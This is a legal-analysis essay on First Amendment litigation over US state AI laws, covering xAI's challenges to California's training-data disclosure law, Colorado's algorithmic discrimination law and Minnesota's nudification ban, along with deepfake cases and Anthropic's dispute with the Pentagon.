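Since January 1, 2026, California's AB 2013 has required developers of generative AI systems available to Californians to post a "high-level summary" of the data they used to build them. The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) reproduces the law's list of twelve topics. A developer must identify the sources or owners of its datasets, explain how the datasets further the system's purpose, describe the types of data and give their quantity, which can be a range. It must say whether the data include copyrighted material, personal information or aggregate consumer information, and whether it bought or licensed the datasets. It must also say how it cleaned the data, when it collected them, when it first used them and whether it used synthetic data, meaning data generated for training rather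 than collected from the world.

Musk's company xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, sued in federal court in Los Angeles just before the law took effect. In January it asked for a preliminary injunction, an order that would block the law during the case. To get one, a company must show that it will probably win. The judge also considers urgency and the balance of harms.

xAI's *Plaintiff X.AI LLC's Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026) begins with property rather than speech. The company argued that its choice of data is a trade secret, and that California was handing this secret to competitors without paying for it, in violation of the Fifth Amendment's ban on taking property without compensation. It also called the law too vague to follow, because a developer could not tell whether a summary should run to "100 words or 100 pages".

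In its First Amendment claim, xAI argued that freedom to speak includes freedom to withhold facts. It relied on *NIFLA*, *X Corp.*, and a 1988 ruling against a law that made professional fundraisers tell donors what share of the money had reached charity. It also accused California of favoring a viewpoint. AB 2013 exempts systems built for security, aircraft operations and national defense, and a legislative analysis mentioned finding and reducing "biases" in training data. xAI inferred from the exemptions and the analysis that the state wanted to influence Grok's output by exposing its training data.

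As a fallback, xAI argued that the law would fail even intermediate scrutiny because consumers care how a model performs and can learn little from a list of its data. It said that its model cards, which report test results, are more useful and that only rivals would gain from the data summaries.

xAI's claims that the disclosures would not help customers and that they would help rivals are difficult to combine. The law asks for a summary, and one too general to help any customer is probably also too general to let a rival copy the model, even though a rival's engineers could understand details that would mean nothing to an ordinary customer. If California did require enough detail to help a rival, xAI's real loss would be commercial. The takings clause, which xAI also invoked, is the part of the Constitution that deals with that kind of loss.

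### Judge Bernal's ruling

Judge Jesus Bernal denied the injunction on March 4, 2026. He first asked whether AB 2013 regulates commercial speech. The summaries it requires don't propose a sale, but the Ninth Circuit also treats required statements as commercial speech if they inform people about actual or possible transactions. Bernal thought the summaries met this test because they help people choose between models. For example, someone with medical questions might want to know whether a developer trained its model on medical data.

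He rejected the viewpoint argument because the passage about biased data came from a labor federation that supported the bill, and nothing in the text suggested a plan to influence outputs. *Sorrell* was different because Vermont's legislators had stated their hostility to drug marketing in the law's findings.

Bernal then had to choose between *Zauderer* and *Central Hudson*. He was inclined to see the required facts as uncontroversial, but noted that the Supreme Court had made only limited use of *Zauderer* outside misleading advertising. AB 2013 doesn't correct any advertisement, so he applied *Central Hudson*'s intermediate scrutiny. That choice is open to doubt because, as Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology (2026), a nonprofit supporting California on appeal, point out, the Ninth Circuit held in the Berkeley case that *Zauderer* also covers disclosures that serve purposes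 other than preventing deception.

The state's victory was tentative because of the level of review. Bernal wrote that it "strains credulity" to claim that no consumer could use the summaries. But he saw a "distinct possibility" that xAI would eventually win, because further evidence might show that the summaries help consumers very little or that the law demands more than it needs to. The law stayed in force because he did not find that outcome probable.

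The comparison with *Lochner* fits best here. If the case goes to trial, a judge may hear experts on how much shoppers gain from reading about datasets, much as Peckham compared the health of bakers with that of other workers. Under rational basis review, the legislature would decide that question. Shanor's and Wu's articles predate AB 2013, so this application extends their argument. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology does not cite Shanor, Wu or *Lochner*. It relies instead on the legal scholar Robert Post, who argued in 2000 that disclosure laws do not put a commercial speaker's autonomy at stake and that they serve the First Amendment by giving the public accurate information.

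### One disclosure under three tests

The seventh topic in AB 2013, whether the datasets include personal information, shows how much depends on the level of review. Suppose a developer may answer with just yes or no.

Under *Zauderer*, California would have to show that the answer is factual and uncontroversial. This should be easy, because the developer writes the answer and can add any explanation it likes. The state would also have to name an interest, such as privacy, and give a sensible reason to think the answer serves it, but it would not need a survey of customers. The developer could still object that the burden was too great, but that objection would be weak because the answer is only one word.

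Intermediate scrutiny would require more evidence. Privacy is a substantial interest, but California would have to show that making developers say whether their training data include personal information directly advances it. Models trained on much of the public web almost certainly learned from some personal information, so nearly every developer might answer yes. The answer would then not help customers choose between models. The state might respond with testimony from hospitals or banks that need the answer before they buy. California would also have to defend the law's breadth. xAI complains, for instance, that the law covers every model released since 2022, including some that few people still use.

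Under strict scrutiny, California would need a compelling interest and a narrowly tailored law. xAI could argue that the state should instead enforce its privacy laws directly or run its own information campaign. The second argument succeeded against California in *NIFLA* because the state already knew what its clinics offered and could advertise them itself. It is weaker here because California can't publish information that only the developer has. Even so, the disclosure requirement would probably fail, because the state would have to prove that a bare "yes" does something important for privacy.

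### The appeal

xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit. Its main argument there, as Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology summarize it, is that commercial speech means only speech that proposes a transaction. The company adds that it has no economic motive to publish the summaries. The nonprofit replies that no tobacco company has a motive to publish health risks either. It compares the summaries to ingredient labels, and notes that xAI's own lawyers drew the same comparison in the trial court while discussing trade secrets.

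California argued in its July 2026 brief that the law served "an important governmental interest" in transparency, according to Law360's *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers*. The Knight Institute, a free-speech organization, supports the state and says in *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) that laws which help accurate product information reach the public should get relaxed review. In the institute's *Public Needs Greater Transparency into How Generative AI Systems Are Built*, one of its lawyers objected to AI companies "deciding what the public gets to know about them".

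xAI asked the court on November 18, 2026 to reverse Bernal's decision, and the judges had published no ruling by November 28, as Popular AI (2026) reported in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*.

Nine days before that hearing, the Ninth Circuit decided a similar dispute about climate reports, *Chamber of Commerce v. Sanchez*. California's SB 253 requires companies with more than $1 billion in annual revenue to report their greenhouse gas emissions, and SB 261 requires those with more than $500 million to report their financial risks from climate change. The court estimated that SB 253 covers about 1,971 companies and SB 261 about 2,675, according to The Dispute Index's *California SB 253 and SB 261 climate disclosure ruling, Ninth Circuit* (2026).

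*Ninth Circuit Allows SB 253 Scope 1 and 2 Reporting to Proceed* (2026), by the law firm WilmerHale, describes how the divided panel distinguished three kinds of report. The judges treated figures on emissions from a company's own operations and the energy it buys as commercial speech. They thought the requirement to report these figures would probably survive intermediate scrutiny, partly because studies had found that such reporting reduced emissions by 7 to 8 percent. They did not decide whether *Zauderer* applied. But they thought the state probably could not require reports on emissions by suppliers and customers, because those reports reveal too little about the company's own business. They also found SB 261 likely unconstitutional in full, because it compelled "subjective ideological assessments".

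This reasoning favors California in the xAI case. A developer's data sources are facts about its own operations, and stating them doesn't commit it to any policy. xAI's strongest objections are to the two topics that cover "intended purpose", but explaining why a developer removed duplicate records is far from taking a side on climate policy. The copyright question is more sensitive because of lawsuits over training data, though a developer that answers yes admits only to using protected works, not to breaking the law. *Sanchez* is less helpful to the state on proof, because California had studies of what emissions reporting achieves and may struggle to find equally good evidence for dataset summaries.

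### Warning labels on social media

Warning requirements are harder to defend than reporting requirements because the state chooses the words. California's AB 56 requires social media platforms to show minors a label based on advice from the U.S. Surgeon General. The label states that social media may benefit some young users but is associated with significant mental health harms and has not been proven safe. NetChoice, a trade association whose members include Google and Meta, sued to block the law in October 2026.

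California can say that the label is literally true, since a Surgeon General did issue such a warning. The Ninth Circuit doesn't always accept literal truth as a defense. In the glyphosate case, it ruled against a warning that would leave shoppers with a disputed impression, even though an international agency had classified the chemical as a probable carcinogen. The AB 56 label also conveys a judgment about how strong the evidence is, and researchers disagree about how much harm social media causes. A notice telling a teenager "you have spent 14 hours here this week" would report a fact and let the teenager decide what to make of it. The platform could dispute little besides the number of hours.

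The distinction between a fact and a scientific conclusion is not sharp, because a warning that cigarettes cause cancer is both. Courts accept it as fact because the evidence is overwhelming, so judges who apply *Zauderer* to a health warning must decide how much scientific agreement is enough. Dissenting in *Lochner* in 1905, Harlan thought that an honest difference of opinion was a reason to uphold a law, but judges in the recent warning cases have treated it as a reason to strike one down. That reversal supports the critics who compare these rulings to *Lochner*, although the recent rulings have a justification that *Lochner* lacked, since the warning laws make someone repeat the state's side of the disagreement.

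### What is at stake for AI safety laws

California's SB 53 requires developers of the most advanced AI models to publish safety frameworks and to disclose how they assess and reduce risks. New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties. Sokhansanj and Arnold expect the outcome of xAI's appeal to affect how courts treat such laws. If the Ninth Circuit limits commercial speech to offers to sell, strict scrutiny could become the normal test for these laws. A ruling that applies *Zauderer* would protect their requirements to disclose facts.

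Their requirements to assess risk are more vulnerable to challenge. The Ninth Circuit rejected SB 261 and also blocked a California law that made online businesses report on the risks their products posed to children, because the law required them to "opine on" children's exposure to harmful content. A lawyer could make the same argument against requiring a report on whether a model might help someone build a weapon. Nobody has measured that risk the way people measure a factory's emissions, and experts disagree about it.

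This argument has good answers. The children's law required companies to judge which speech was harmful, and SB 261 required them to address a contested public issue. A safety framework describes what a developer tests for in its own product and what it will do if a test goes badly. That is closer to the existing moderation policies that the court in *X Corp.* said a state might require platforms to publish. A developer could also comply with a framework that called catastrophic risk remote, as long as it explained its reasons. These distinctions should save most of SB 53, but they are inferences from cases about other subjects, and a court could reasonably treat a forecast of catastrophe as opinion.

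Illinois's SB 315 concerns audits, which raise a slightly different problem. A duty to let an auditor inspect records regulates conduct and doesn't require the company to say anything. But if the company must also publish the auditor's conclusions, it has to convey someone else's judgment about its safety. Public companies already do this with their financial audits, which is a good precedent for the state, although accountants have agreed standards and AI auditors have few.

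Legislators can reduce the danger through careful drafting. Sokhansanj and Arnold advise them to ask for facts rather than judgments, connect each disclosure to a product, and avoid making companies adopt the government's framing of a disputed issue. Making each requirement able to stand alone would also help. After *Sanchez*, a district judge must decide whether SB 253 can survive without its rule on suppliers' and customers' emissions. If it can't, California will lose the emissions reports that the Ninth Circuit was willing to allow.

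## Lawsuits against laws that restrict what AI systems and platforms produce

When California requires xAI to describe its training data, xAI is plainly the speaker. It is less clear who is speaking when Grok answers a question, because nobody at xAI wrote the answer and usually nobody there reads it. If the answer is not speech, a state can regulate it like any other product feature, and the company has no free-speech claim for critics to compare with *Lochner*.

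### Whether a model's output is speech

The Supreme Court has come closest to this question in a case about social media. Florida and Texas passed laws in 2021 that limited how large platforms could remove or demote posts, because legislators believed the platforms were silencing conservatives. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Court sent both cases back to the lower courts, which had not considered how the laws applied to services such as direct messages. But Justice Kagan explained in the majority opinion that a platform makes expressive choices when it selects and ranks posts by its own standards, much as a newspaper does when it selects articles. Texas therefore probably could not force Facebook to alter its main feed to change the balance of views.

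Kagan left open whether the First Amendment protects feeds that simply show people more of what they click on. Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who joined Kagan's opinion, also asked in a separate opinion whether a human being with First Amendment rights makes an expressive choice when a platform's owners tell an AI tool to remove "hateful" posts and leave the tool to determine which posts those are. An owner who writes a list of banned words clearly makes such a choice, even if software deletes the posts.

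In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a chatbot company asked a federal court in Florida to dismiss a lawsuit, arguing that the First Amendment protected its chatbot's words. Megan Garcia had sued the company after her 14-year-old son, who had talked with the chatbot for months, died by suicide. Judge Anne Conway refused to dismiss the case because she was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that the output was speech. The company had compared chatbots with video games and other protected media, she reasoned, but hadn't explained why words strung together by a language model are speech. She did let the company rely on its users' right to receive speech. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeals court reviewed her decision.

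xAI's lawyers developed the argument about users in xAI's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), which opened its suit against Colorado. They argued that people have a right to receive Grok's answers whether or not Grok has any right to give them. In 1965 the Supreme Court struck down a restriction on foreign political propaganda sent by mail. The foreign authors had no First Amendment rights, but the Americans who would have received the mail did.

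This argument fits chatbots well, because people ask them about politics and medicine for the same reasons they read books. Like the Virginia pharmacy case, it places the right with the person who wants the information. It is weaker for outputs that nobody wants to read, such as a score that one program passes to another.

Some defenders of AI companies go further and treat the developer as the speaker. NetChoice describes every stage of AI development as a series of protected editorial judgments. Writing for the Cato Institute, Inserra (2026) makes the same case in *xAI Sues Over Yet Another Colorado Law That Threatens Free Expression*, comparing the choice of training data and restrictions to the work of a newspaper's editorial board. The comparison is convincing when a developer instructs its model how to discuss abortion. It is weaker for an answer that the developer never foresaw or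 tried to prevent, because an editor normally reads an article before printing it. xAI's statement that it built Grok to answer only to evidence and reason also fits poorly with the idea that Grok expresses the company's own opinions, although newspapers claim to be objective too without losing their rights.

Tim Wu objected to the whole development in *The First Amendment Is Out of Control*, an essay that *The New York Times* published the day after the *Moody* decision. He argued that judges had turned a protection for unpopular opinions into one for "companies and machines", hindering legislatures trying to deal with real problems. Mike Masnick, who runs the technology site Techdirt, and Jacob Sullum of the libertarian magazine *Reason* replied by defending strong limits on government power over speech. TechFreedom, a technology policy group, argues that those limits should also cover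 AI because people use it to express themselves and learn.

Wu's critics have the stronger argument on the facts of *Moody*. Florida and Texas wanted to change which political opinions people saw, and giving a state that power is no less dangerous when software does the sorting. But their argument doesn't settle what to do about a law with a different purpose, such as keeping a landlord's software from rejecting tenants because of their race.

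### xAI's suit against Colorado

Colorado passed such a law, SB 24-205, in 2024. It covered AI systems that play a substantial part in "consequential decisions", such as whether someone gets a job, a loan or an apartment. Developers would have had to use reasonable care to protect people from "algorithmic discrimination", which the law defined as unlawful differential treatment or impact that disfavors people because of characteristics such as race, age or disability. The definition excluded efforts to widen a pool of applicants in order to "increase diversity or redress historical discrimination". A violation could cost $20,000.

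xAI sued on April 9, 2026. The company argued that the law was content-based because it burdened Grok's answers about job applicants but not its answers about protein folding. It called the law viewpoint-based as well, because of the exception for diversity. On xAI's account, a developer could comply only by making its model repeat the state's views on race, and users would get "sanitized" answers in place of accurate ones.

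The Justice Department (2026) moved to join the suit on xAI's side two weeks later, and the court agreed the same day. The department relied on the Equal Protection Clause rather than on free speech. It argued that the law pushed companies to prevent unintended differences between groups while excusing discrimination that promotes diversity. If a court struck down the law on that ground, critics could not attribute the result to the First Amendment.

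No court has ruled on any of these claims. On April 27, the court put the case on hold at both sides' request, in an order reproduced in Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser*. Colorado may not act on violations of the law, or of a replacement passed in the same session, that occur up to 14 days after the court rules on xAI's request for a preliminary injunction. xAI must make that request within 28 days after the state adopts final rules. The rules were still in draft on October 26, when Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, asked for changes on behalf of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce. The docket showed no ruling by mid-November.

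Meanwhile, the legislature replaced SB 24-205 before it took effect. Governor Jared Polis signed the new law, SB 26-189, on May 14. It drops the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination (DLA Piper, *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation*, 2026). From January 1, 2027, a business must instead tell people when an automated tool will materially influence an important decision about them (Zweifel-Keegan, *A view from DC*, 2026). If the decision goes against someone, the business must explain the tool's role and let the person ask how to correct inaccurate data. EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* suggests that these changes may make some or all of xAI's claims moot.

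Critics therefore can't count Colorado's law among those that judges struck down. The lawsuit may have added to the pressure on legislators, but that pressure began before the suit. Polis had expressed reservations when he signed the first law. Attorney General Philip Weiser, whom xAI later sued, called it "really problematic" in August 2025, and the legislature had already postponed it once. Companies that disliked the law persuaded legislators to change it, which is how Wu thinks powerful interests should win.

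### Speech, or decisions about jobs and housing

The dispute still matters because other states may pass laws like the first one. Suppose a landlord asks Grok to rank ten applicants for an apartment, and Grok puts the Black applicants last for no good reason. The ranking consists of words, as does an employer's note telling a manager to hire only men. Civil rights laws have long forbidden decisions like these, and the Supreme Court explained in 2006 that a ban on race discrimination in hiring can require an employer to take down a "White Applicants Only" sign.

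An older case comes closer to the position of a developer, which supplies material for other people's decisions. In *Pittsburgh Press v. Human Relations Commission* (1973), the Court ruled five to four that a city could forbid a newspaper to sort job advertisements into columns for men and women. The majority ruled for the city because the columns helped employers do something illegal, even though the newspaper wasn't hiring anyone and arranging a page is a kind of editorial judgment. The newspaper could still print editorials against the city's law.

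Colorado could have made a similar distinction. The statute would not cover Grok's answer to a user who asked whether civil rights law goes too far, because nobody would use that answer to decide on a job or a loan. A duty of care in ranking tenants would leave xAI free to say anything it liked about race.

xAI has two good answers. One is that the law reached well past decisions. It covered any content that someone used "as a basis" for one, and the company's lawyers give the example of a judge who has an AI system list law clerk applicants with their schools and grades. The other is practical. Grok is a general model, so a change that makes it more cautious about job applicants might also affect what it tells a student writing about hiring. A developer could respond by adjusting the model only for hiring tools, or by forbidding customers to use it for hiring, but neither measure is perfect.

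Inserra adds a recent decision that makes it harder for a state to defend a law by calling it a regulation of conduct. Colorado had banned licensed counselors from trying to change a minor's sexual orientation or gender identity. According to Law360's *How Litigants Are Testing Conversion Therapy Ruling's Scope*, a trial judge treated the ban as regulation of professional conduct and applied rational basis review. The Supreme Court disagreed in 2026, holding 8–1 that the ban, as applied to the Christian counselor who sued, restricted speech based on viewpoint.

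The counselor only talked with her clients, so the state could regulate only what she said, whereas Colorado's SB 24-205 applied because somebody would act on a model's output by refusing a loan or an apartment. That difference should protect a narrow rule about the decisions themselves, but not a rule that made a chatbot take the state's side whenever a user asked about racial justice. xAI reads the Colorado law as doing the latter, which is doubtful because the statute's definition covered only "unlawful" treatment or impact. The exception for diversity is harder to defend, although widening a pool of applicants is also conduct, and equal protection seems a more natural basis than free speech for challenging the exception.

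A victory for xAI on its broadest theory would be the clearest example yet of First Amendment Lochnerism. Employers and lenders increasingly make decisions with software that produces text. If strict scrutiny applied whenever a law concerned that text, a company could avoid much of civil rights law by having a chatbot make decisions that a manager used to make.

### Minnesota's ban on "nudification"

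xAI's other suit concerns software that turns an ordinary photograph into a realistic nude. Minnesota legislators passed a ban in 2026 with only one vote against it in either chamber. The law forbids website operators, software developers and others to let users create a realistic image of an identifiable person that shows an intimate body part missing from the original photograph. A company can owe $500,000 for each violation, and victims can sue for damages. MPR News (2026) mentions exceptions for work that requires technical or artistic skill.

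xAI filed suit on July 27, five days before the law took effect. The company said that it already forbids nude deepfakes of people who have not consented, and that the law would also catch harmless pictures. By the account in TechSpot's *xAI loses legal battle against Minnesota nudification law*, its examples included shirtless men and people in swimwear. It also calculated that a business whose users made 100,000 such images would owe $50 billion.

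Judge Donovan Frank refused a temporary order on July 31 and a preliminary injunction on September 4. AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison* explains that he faulted xAI mainly for waiting nearly three months after the governor signed the law. He also found that xAI had not shown irreparable harm (harm that a later victory could not undo) and that the balance of harms favored the state. He did not discuss whether the law was constitutional.

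xAI appealed, and on October 2 the Eighth Circuit put the law on hold for the length of the appeal, as MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026) describes. The order was one sentence long and gave no reasons, according to Bot Mutiny's *Appeals Court Pauses Minnesota's AI Nudification Ban as xAI Appeals* (2026). It is therefore impossible to tell whether the judges thought that the law was probably unconstitutional, that xAI had acted quickly enough, or both.

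The state's best legal argument comes from *Moody*. xAI wants the court to block the whole law, which *Moody* makes difficult even in a free-speech case because the challenger must show that the law's unconstitutional uses substantially outweigh its constitutional ones. The Minnesota Attorney General's Office argued that xAI had effectively conceded that the law has many valid uses. For example, the First Amendment doesn't protect child sexual abuse material, and the state says that products such as Grok Imagine, xAI's image generator, have produced a "staggering amount" of it. The industry won *Moody* in 2024, but the decision also helps states resist broad industry challenges, which critics of the Court seldom mention.

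Minnesota also has a stronger reason to regulate content than New York had in *Central Hudson*, where the state could have raised prices instead. A fake nude injures the person in it because of what it shows, so a state cannot prevent that injury without restricting the image. Minnesota could limit punishment to the users who make such images, some of whom xAI has begun to sue, but punishment would come after the image exists and may have spread.

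xAI's complaint about overbreadth deserves attention all the same. Techdirt's *Judge To xAI* (2026) shows no fondness for the company or for nudification apps, yet Masnick thinks the law is not narrowly tailored. The size of the penalty makes this worse. The profit motive that Justice Powell relied on in *Central Hudson* is weak here. A company earns very little from one generated image, so a possible fine of $500,000 gives it every reason to block pictures that the law allows. xAI said before the law took effect that it would limit its services in Minnesota, and it gave satirical images and animated family photographs as examples of what users would lose. Legislators could keep most of the ban's benefit and remove much of this problem by defining intimate body parts more narrowly and reducing the penalty for accidental failures.

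### Political deepfakes

Courts have also ruled against laws on AI-generated election material, but often in suits by people whom the First Amendment has traditionally protected. In 2024, Christopher Kohls parodied a Kamala Harris campaign advertisement, using an imitation of her voice to call her "the ultimate diversity hire". California soon passed AB 2839, which restricted deceptive AI-generated material about candidates and required a label on parody. On Kohls's video, the label would have had to fill the screen. Judge John Mendez blocked most of the law in October 2024 and struck it down in August 2025.

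In *Kohls v. Bonta*, X Corp. and the video site Rumble joined a challenge to a companion law, AB 2655, which required large platforms to block or label such material. Mendez ruled for them under a federal statute that limits platforms' liability for what users post, and did not decide their free-speech claim.

The Montana case involved a political committee rather than a technology company. AI Challenge Watch's *Accountability in State Government v. Knudsen* reports that the committee mailed flyers with photographs of candidates altered to add pride flags and preferred pronouns. Three candidates complained under the state's deepfake law, and Montana's campaign regulator opened an investigation. On September 16, 2026, a federal judge granted the committee a preliminary injunction. The judge accepted that protecting elections is a compelling interest but found that the law restricted speech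 by viewpoint and was not narrowly tailored. The injunction covers only the committee and its treasurer, so Montana can still enforce the law against others.

Some voters may have believed that the candidates posed with those flags, and a correction might not reach them before election day. That is a real drawback of protecting the flyers, but the alternative gives officials the power to investigate political mail during a campaign because candidates dislike it. Even Wu's test would protect these speakers, since their message was political.

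These rulings don't require courts to treat everything a model generates as speech. Kohls chose his joke and published it, so he was a speaker whatever software he used. But a state could have stopped him just as effectively by banning software that imitates politicians, so courts sometimes need to let toolmakers assert their users' rights, even if they doubt that the tool's output is itself speech. xAI can make that argument for a Minnesotan who wants to create satire, but it helps xAI much less when the user is a landlord who wants a biased ranking.

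Courts have also ruled against political speakers. In *Kohls v. Ellison*, the Eighth Circuit refused in February 2026 to block Minnesota's election deepfake law. The law covers material spread without the depicted person's consent within 90 days before an election, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *No Preliminary Injunction in Challenge to Minnesota Election Deepfake Law* (2026). Bloomberg Law's *Minnesota Political Deepfake Ban to Stay in Place During Lawsuit* (2026) reports that state representative Mary Franson had waited 16 months to ask for an injunction. Eight months after that ruling, the same court gave xAI the relief it had denied Franson, but xAI had waited only three months, and two orders are too few to show that the court favors companies.

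### Anthropic and the Pentagon

A company may also need the First Amendment when the government punishes it for its opinions. Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, sought assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer (2026), in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, reports that a federal court in California found in August that one such designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. In September a federal appeals court voted 2–1 to uphold a parallel designation under a different law, and that ruling still stood in mid-November. The California ruling did not concern economic regulation, so the comparison with *Lochner* does not apply to it. If companies had no free-speech rights, Anthropic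 could not have made its retaliation claim.
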